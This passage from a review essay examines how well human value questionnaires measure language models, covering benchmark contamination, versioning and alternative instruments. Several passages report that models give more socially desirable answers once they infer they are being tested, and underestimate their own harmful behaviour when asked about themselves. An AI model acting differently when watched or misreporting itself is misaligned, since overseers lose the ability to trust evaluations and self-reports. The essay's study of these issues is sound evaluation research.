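*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* compared Schwartz's questionnaires with a task closer to everyday use. The researchers took 104 real requests for help or advice, each with five possible replies, and measured how likely eight open models were to produce each reply. They combined these probabilities with the values that people had associated with the replies to build a value profile of each model, which they compared with its questionnaire results. The models' value rankings on the 40-item and 21-item questionnaires correlated at 0.74 on average, but the rankings from the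 40-item questionnaire correlated at only 0.31 with the rankings from the replies.

The replies also lacked the questionnaire's internal structure. On the 40-item questionnaire, the value an item belonged to explained 53% of the variation in a model's item scores, compared with 23% for random labels. For the replies, it explained about 4%, no more than random labels would.

People's questionnaire scores helped predict which replies they identified with, so the two methods are not simply unrelated. But the reply scores are limited because they measure how likely a model is to produce five prepared texts, not what it would write freely. These probabilities also depend partly on the length of a text, though adjusting for length did not remove the gap.

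Asking a model to play a character widened the difference between its questionnaire scores and its replies. When seven models answered as, for example, an older person or a left-wing voter, their questionnaire scores usually shifted as the European Social Survey would predict. The average similarity to the real group differences was 0.60 for the questionnaires, where 1 is a perfect match, and −0.03 for the replies. Prompting a model to answer as a member of a national or demographic group may therefore do little to make its advice resemble that group's, even if its questionnaire scores shift as expected.

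Studies with other designs also find a gap between the values models state and the actions they choose. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) found substantial differences between the two in six models. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) found across 4,941 scenarios that the gap persisted when models reasoned explicitly about values first. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) gave four models the same items as multiple-choice questions and as tasks to carry out, and obtained different value profiles from the two formats.

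*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) covers the most recent models in this research, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, though OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer ones. Blandfort and Pawar asked models to predict how often they would misbehave, give in to pushback or succeed under various conditions, then compared the predictions with measured behaviour in nine evaluations. They did not use value questionnaires.

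| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's view of itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its view of AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| The model's view of itself, after seeing the exact test items | 0.24 |
| Its view of AI agents in general, after seeing the items | 0.28 |
| Other models' views of themselves, after seeing the items | 0.35 |
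| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Models' answers predicted their behaviour at least as well when the question was about AI agents in general as when it was about themselves, and other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own did. The third row alone therefore doesn't show that models have any knowledge of themselves. Models also gave lower estimates of harmful behaviour when asked about themselves. The frontier models were no better at identifying how they differed from other models.

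Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge several studies in which stated preferences predicted behaviour in particular settings. They object that those studies did not check whether a model's behaviour could be predicted equally well from other models' measured behaviour or from a general description of an AI assistant. The objection is fair, but a developer who needs only a rough forecast may not care why it is accurate.

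### Published items and suspected tests

Schwartz's and Haidt's questionnaires and their scoring keys are on the internet, so models have probably encountered them in training. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on the PVQ-40, the first Moral Foundations Questionnaire and two personality tests. When the researchers removed the most informative word from an item, models restored it 39% of the time on average, and GPT-5 did so 79% of the time. Models were also very good at identifying which construct an item measured. When asked to produce a particular score, GPT-5 missed by only 0.10 points on average, compared with about 2 points for random answers.

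Only some of this is evidence of memorization. A model can guess that an item about caring for close friends measures benevolence without having seen the questionnaire, and hitting a target score mainly requires understanding the answer scale. When models had to reproduce an item from its number, their versions were on average no closer to the original than a short definition of the construct would be. GPT-5 did clearly better, which suggests that memorization may be a bigger problem in more capable models. Han and colleagues used only English items. They showed that models can adjust their answers when asked, but did not show that models do so without being asked.

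*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* tested whether obvious wording affects ordinary answers by rewriting the 40 portraits to make the values less obvious. The share of variation explained by value fell from 53% to 43%, but it fell in only five of the eight models, and the difference could be due to chance. The effect was clearer on a personality test, where the share fell from 49% to 24%.

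They also compared four models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Tuning raised the explained share from 42% to 61% on the original portraits but left it at about 45% on the rewritten ones. Part of what looks like a coherent set of values may therefore be an assistant's consistent response to familiar value words.

A language model's answers can also change when it suspects that it is being tested. *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Salecha and colleagues, in which GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and PaLM-2 gave more socially desirable answers once they had seen enough personality items to infer that they were taking a test. People do this as well, but benchmarks are especially prone to the problem because they usually consist of many similar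 questions with no other apparent purpose.

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tested forced choice, a remedy from psychology in which respondents choose between equally desirable statements. They gave nine models characters with known personality profiles and told them either to answer honestly or to make a good impression. Scores differed greatly between the two instructions on ordinary rating scales, but much less with forced choice, which still largely recovered the intended profiles. This supports forced choice as protection against flattering answers, but not against a model that plays one character in a test and behaves differently elsewhere.

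### Inherited faults and new ones

Some of these faults come with the human questionnaire, while others arise or become much worse when a language model answers it.

| Fault | In people | In language models |
|---|---|---|
| A scale combines different values or leaves some out | Present | Inherited with the items |
| Respondents give socially desirable answers | Present | Present, and training may strengthen it |
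| The order of the options changes the answers | Usually a small effect | Often a large effect |
| Scores say little about behaviour | Scores have some predictive value | Little or no predictive value in most of these tests |
| Respondents know the items and scoring rules | Uncommon | Common |
| There is no agreed population to sample | Not a problem | Unresolved |

Psychologists' revisions mainly address the first fault. Splitting fairness into equality and proportionality, for example, would stop a benchmark from averaging two different concerns, but would not make a model's answers predict its advice. New items might also be less familiar to models until they too appear in training data. Researchers have to observe what the models do to find out whether the scores are related to behaviour.

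## Fixing one instrument, revising it or using several

Even when a benchmark's scores match behaviour, its developers have to deal with changes in the questionnaire behind it. They can keep the version they started with, move to each new one, or use several instruments at once. The history of the six questionnaires seems to count against keeping one version.

### The argument from past revision

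The argument runs as follows:

1. Researchers have repeatedly revised or replaced the main value questionnaires.
2. They often discovered the reasons for doing so only after a questionnaire was in wide use.
3. Today's versions are not so much better that the pattern should stop with them.
4. A benchmark tied to one version will therefore probably carry faults that nobody has found yet.

The first premise is true of all six instruments, but some of the changes did not correct a fault. Hofstede's later dimensions covered new subjects, and Schwartz divided ten values into nineteen mainly to gain detail. The European Social Survey has used the same 21 portraits since 2002. Researchers may also have changed these six questionnaires more often than most, because they are famous and so attract more critics.

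The second premise holds for only some of the faults. Inglehart's four goals never included jobs, but this became a serious problem only in the 1980s, when inflation fell and unemployment rose. Critics objected to the single fairness scale in 2013, five years after the first Moral Foundations Questionnaire, and the version that split the scale came out in 2023. Other faults were visible from the start. Anyone could work out in 1931 that the six scores in the Study of Values had a fixed total, and Allport conceded within two years that the social scale was unreliable. Benchmark authors can avoid faults like these by reading the literature. Most of the faults discovered late were found when a questionnaire was used in new conditions or with a new population, and language models are a very unfamiliar population.

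One could object to the third premise that revision is a sign of healthy science, and that if each version corrects the last, a long record of revision is a reason to trust the latest one. The second Moral Foundations Questionnaire supports this, since its care scale is much more consistent than the old one, but the 2013 version of Hofstede's module did badly after four revisions. Revisions can also introduce faults, as when the Moral Foundations Questionnaire's new equality scale turned out to be mostly about income. The science is healthy because researchers keep correcting their instruments, and a benchmark tied to one version gets none of the later corrections. The objection makes it less likely that today's versions are badly flawed, but it is also a reason to build benchmarks that can change.

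A different objection is that a flawed measure can still track change. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high will show correctly that someone has lost five. If each model's score is its true value *T* plus an error *b*, the difference between two models is

(*T*₂ − *T*₁) + (*b*₂ − *b*₁)

and the second part disappears if the error is the same for both. This is a good defence of many imperfect scales, but the error has to stay constant. In language models it may not. When Han and colleagues had models fill in words missing from questionnaire items, GPT-4o succeeded 40% of the time, GPT-4.1 46% and GPT-5 79%. If familiarity with the items affects the answers, a comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-5 will mix a difference in values with a difference in familiarity. A constant scale that combines two concerns, like the old fairness scale, also can't show which of them has changed.

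The argument therefore gives a benchmark's authors good reason to plan for faults they can't yet see, but it doesn't show that those faults will be large or affect every comparison.

### The case for constant items

The best case for leaving a questionnaire alone comes from social surveys. *The Laws of Studying Societal Change* (Smith, 2005) gives the rule as "The way to measure change is not to change the measure." If a survey is repeated with different wording, nobody can tell whether the wording or the passage of time changed the answers. Between 1936 and 1972, American pollsters asked people ten times whether they would vote for a woman as president, but used five different wordings, which makes the trend much harder to read.

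Consistent grading matters as much as consistent wording. Researchers in Detroit asked an open question in 1955 and again in 1971, and the answers seemed to have changed considerably. When the 1971 team regraded the 1955 answers, the differences disappeared. AI researchers who use one language model to grade another could likewise mistake a change in grading for a change in the answers if they replace the grader between tests. They can avoid this by keeping the old answers and regrading them with the new grader.

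The benefits of keeping the same questions take years to appear. The General Social Survey has surveyed Americans since 1972. The sociologist Peter Marsden, who saw its early results as a student and later helped to run it, told the University of Chicago Magazine that people didn't get "a glimmer of what could happen" until the 1980s. A benchmark that changes its questions every year will never build up such a record of comparable answers.

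Smith adds a second rule for when the same words no longer measure the same thing. A question about spending to "halt the rising crime rate" stopped making sense when crime was no longer rising. As support for racial integration grew, so many people gave the same answer to some other questions that the answers no longer distinguished between respondents. Value benchmarks face the same risk if developers train every model to give the approved answer.

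Smith thinks the first rule is enough in the vast majority of cases. Of ten basic background questions in the General Social Survey, six kept the same measure from 1972 to 2004. But these six include sex, age and household size, which are much easier to define than fairness. Even marital status, another of the six, needed an extra question once many couples lived together without marrying.

### Dated versions and a retirement rule

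Developers can keep a benchmark's items fixed for a period and state in advance when that period will end. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) recommends showing a version number wherever the benchmark's name appears, archiving old versions, and writing a retirement plan when the benchmark is created. Its reasons for retiring a benchmark include contamination (models having seen the items in training), assumptions that no longer hold, and changes in what words mean.

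They also distinguish retiring part of an instrument from retiring all of it. For example, a benchmark based on the first Moral Foundations Questionnaire could drop its fairness scale and keep its loyalty scale, with a note on how to read the old fairness scores. This would preserve more of the record than starting again.

A version label helps only if it is accurate. *Agent-ValueBench* labels one of its value systems PVQ40, the name of Schwartz's 2001 questionnaire of 40 portraits. But the 29 dimensions listed under that label include "face", a value Schwartz added to his theory in 2012. A reader who sees only the label can't tell which version of the theory the scores are based on.

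San Joaquin and colleagues deliberately set no thresholds, which leaves open the hardest decision, such as how many items a model must recognize before a scale should be retired. They also note that AI companies have little reason to retire a benchmark on which their models do well, and that a benchmark's creators may want to protect their earlier work. They therefore propose that governments or independent panels publish lists of retired benchmarks. For values benchmarks, this would give those bodies some say over which moral categories developers use.

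### Linking an old version to a new one

When a benchmark changes, researchers can give both versions to the same models and estimate how the scores correspond. The General Social Survey did something similar from 1988 to 1990, when it classified occupations under both the old and the new system. Language models are convenient for this because they can answer the second version in a new session, with no memory of the first.

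Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, gives the simplest form of the link:

new score = α + β × old score + error

Suppose four invented models take both versions of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. A fifth took only the old version before its developer withdrew it.

| Model | Old loyalty | New loyalty | Old fairness | New proportionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
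| 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 3.5 | Unknown | 3.5 | Unknown |

The best-fitting line for loyalty, 1.4 + 0.56 × old score, gives Model 5 a new loyalty score of 1.4 + 1.96 = 3.36 and misses the other four models by no more than 0.12. For proportionality, the best-fitting line is 3.75 − 0.10 × old fairness score, which gives Model 5 a score of 3.40. This prediction is much less reliable, because the line misses two of the other four models by 1.05 points. The old fairness score is almost no help in predicting proportionality, and no formula can recover a distinction that the old items didn't make.

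Linking scores on real benchmarks takes far more than four models. Costa examined two versions of a test that estimates the length of task an AI model can complete half the time. Seven models had taken both versions. Each doubling on the old version corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, so a simple shift, which adds a constant to the old scores, would have been wrong. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure from a simple shift would take about 31 models for this test and 23 for a pair of general knowledge tests. For the general knowledge tests, the result also depended on whether the analysis used raw percentages or transformed them first.

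The models should also cover the whole range of scores, which may be difficult with values. In *Agent-ValueBench*, fourteen models' scores for family loyalty ranged only from 6.5 to 8.2. A link estimated from such similar models would be unreliable for a model with unusual scores. Developers also withdraw old models, so researchers have to run both versions while the models are still available.

### Several instruments side by side

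Using more than one questionnaire makes a benchmark less dependent on the faults of any single one. *ValueBench* (Ren, Ye and colleagues, 2024) took items from 44 questionnaires covering 453 dimensions, including personality traits as well as values. The researchers turned each item into a request for advice, so a statement about enjoying an orderly life might become a question about whether to live that way. Another model then rated each of the tested model's free-form replies from 0 (no) to 10 (yes).

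Their results are somewhat reassuring about using different versions of a questionnaire. Two questionnaires, from 1993 and 2000, measure people's need for definite answers with different items, and the six models had very similar profiles on both. But this is only one pair, and both questionnaires have the same five scales, so the results can't show what happens when a revision changes the scales.

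*Agent-ValueBench* (2026) follows a similar plan and covers 28 value systems and 332 dimensions. Its 4,335 tasks require a model to act, for example by using software tools, in situations where two values conflict. On Schwartz's values, its fourteen models tended to score high on security, self-direction and universalism, as the six models in *ValueBench* had. But benevolence, which was also high in *ValueBench*, was among the three lowest. The models and tasks were both different, and either could explain this result, so two benchmarks that draw on the same questionnaire won't necessarily agree.

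The harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, also affected the results. When researchers changed only the harness, Kimi K2.5's purity score went from 3.50 to 7.03. In 74% of 93 such comparisons, each within a single model, the highest and lowest scores differed by more than one point. A dated version of an agent benchmark therefore has to specify the harness as well as the items.

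Longer lists of scores also produce more false differences. If a statistical test wrongly reports a difference 5% of the time, comparing two identical models on 453 dimensions would produce about 23 false differences. A company could advertise whichever ones made its model look better.

Putting different benchmarks on a common scale can simplify the results. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) does this by fitting a curve to each benchmark, assuming that all of them reflect one underlying ability. Every curve rises with that ability, so the basic method ranks the models in the same order on every benchmark. That may be reasonable for general competence, but a model that ranks high on care need not rank high on authority. Separate scores are therefore safer for values, even if they are harder to read.

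Several instruments can also miss the same things. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* combines Schwartz's values, moral foundations and morality as cooperation in one set of statements. Schwartz's theory provides the main structure and the other two help with coverage and interpretation, so the three are not independent checks. In *Agent-ValueBench*, one model wrote the tasks for all 28 systems and another graded them. Psychologists reviewed the tasks and grading rules, but any bias they missed could affect every system, and agreement among the systems would then look like confirmation.

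### Categories drawn from data

Researchers can also start from what models say in real conversations. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) sampled 700,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for subjective judgment. Claude itself labelled the values in each conversation, which produced 3,307 different labels. A clustering program grouped labels with similar meanings into 266 clusters, then 26, then five: practical, epistemic (concerned with knowledge), social, protective and personal.

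Practical and epistemic values made up more than half of the values Huang and colleagues counted. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of the conversations and transparency in 17.4%. Few of the human value frameworks they examined included values such as logical coherence. This is the best evidence that questionnaires written for people miss some of the same values, and that adding another such questionnaire might not help.

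It is weaker evidence about what Claude values. People often ask an assistant for practical help, and a reply can be thorough because the task requires it. If Claude writes a prayer on request, it is unclear whether religious devotion is Claude's value or the user's. Claude may also be inclined to find helpfulness in its own replies. Human reviewers agreed with 98.8% of the labels in a sample of 80 conversations, but agreeing with a label they had already seen is easier than producing the same one independently. Nobody measured how often the reviewers agreed with each other.

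Researchers also have to choose how many clusters to sort values into, and Huang and colleagues edited the clusters' names by hand. Other researchers sort the same ideas differently. *ABench* (2026), which derives 158 values from official frameworks and sociological literature, puts freedom under social order, beside the rule of law. Schwartz puts freedom under self-direction, almost opposite conformity. In Huang's taxonomy, autonomy appears in several places, including as a patient's right and as a way for teams to work.

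Newer projects that start from data face similar decisions. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) began with real requests to chatbots, kept the common kinds that seemed likely to involve values, and merged those that overlapped. Keeping only common kinds could exclude a rare request with serious moral consequences. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* groups values by how models' scores on them correlate, so it relies less on similarity of meaning. But language models also identify and score the values, so their tendencies can shape the result. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026), which builds a hierarchy of values from everyday dilemmas, notes that categories drawn from data can reproduce cultural and social biases and need checks on their stability. One check would be to split the conversations in half and see whether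 both halves produce the same clusters.

Data-derived categories can't replace a benchmark before release, because they require records of people using the model. They also make it harder to compare results over time. If epistemic values become more common next year, Claude may have changed, or more people may be asking it to check facts.

### Fresh items for each test

Writing new items is the most direct answer to contamination. *Raising the Bar* (2024) describes a system that writes questions during the test and adjusts their difficulty to each AI model. In a standard statistical model of exams, the information from a yes-or-no item is proportional to *P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the probability of a pass. An item that an AI model passes half the time gives 0.25, while one that it passes 95% of the time gives 0.0475, less than a fifth as much. The system therefore aims for questions at the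 limit of what the AI model can handle, and trains its question generator on the answers.

This suits a test with an agreed standard, such as whether a model avoids harmful replies, but it fits poorly with a choice between tradition and novelty, where neither answer is a failure. Different models also receive different questions, so any comparison between them depends on the system's estimates of how difficult each question is.

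New items also lack the evidence that psychologists collected for the old ones. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* notes that tests of models' behaviour often use items that nobody has independently linked to the value they are meant to measure. For *Agent-ValueBench*, psychologists checked or repaired every generated task, which is good practice but slow.

New wording doesn't hide a question's purpose either, because models that can tell which value an old question measures could do the same with a new one on the same subject. Tasks may be harder to recognize as tests of values if the conflict between values emerges only as the model works, as is intended in *Agent-ValueBench*.

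A benchmark could combine new items with a small, unpublished set that stays the same. The constant items would link one year's test to the next, as Costa recommends, and the new ones would show whether the results extend beyond familiar questions. If results on the two sets began to diverge, researchers would still have to find out whether the cause was a change in the models' values, in their familiarity with the constant items, or in the quality of the new ones.
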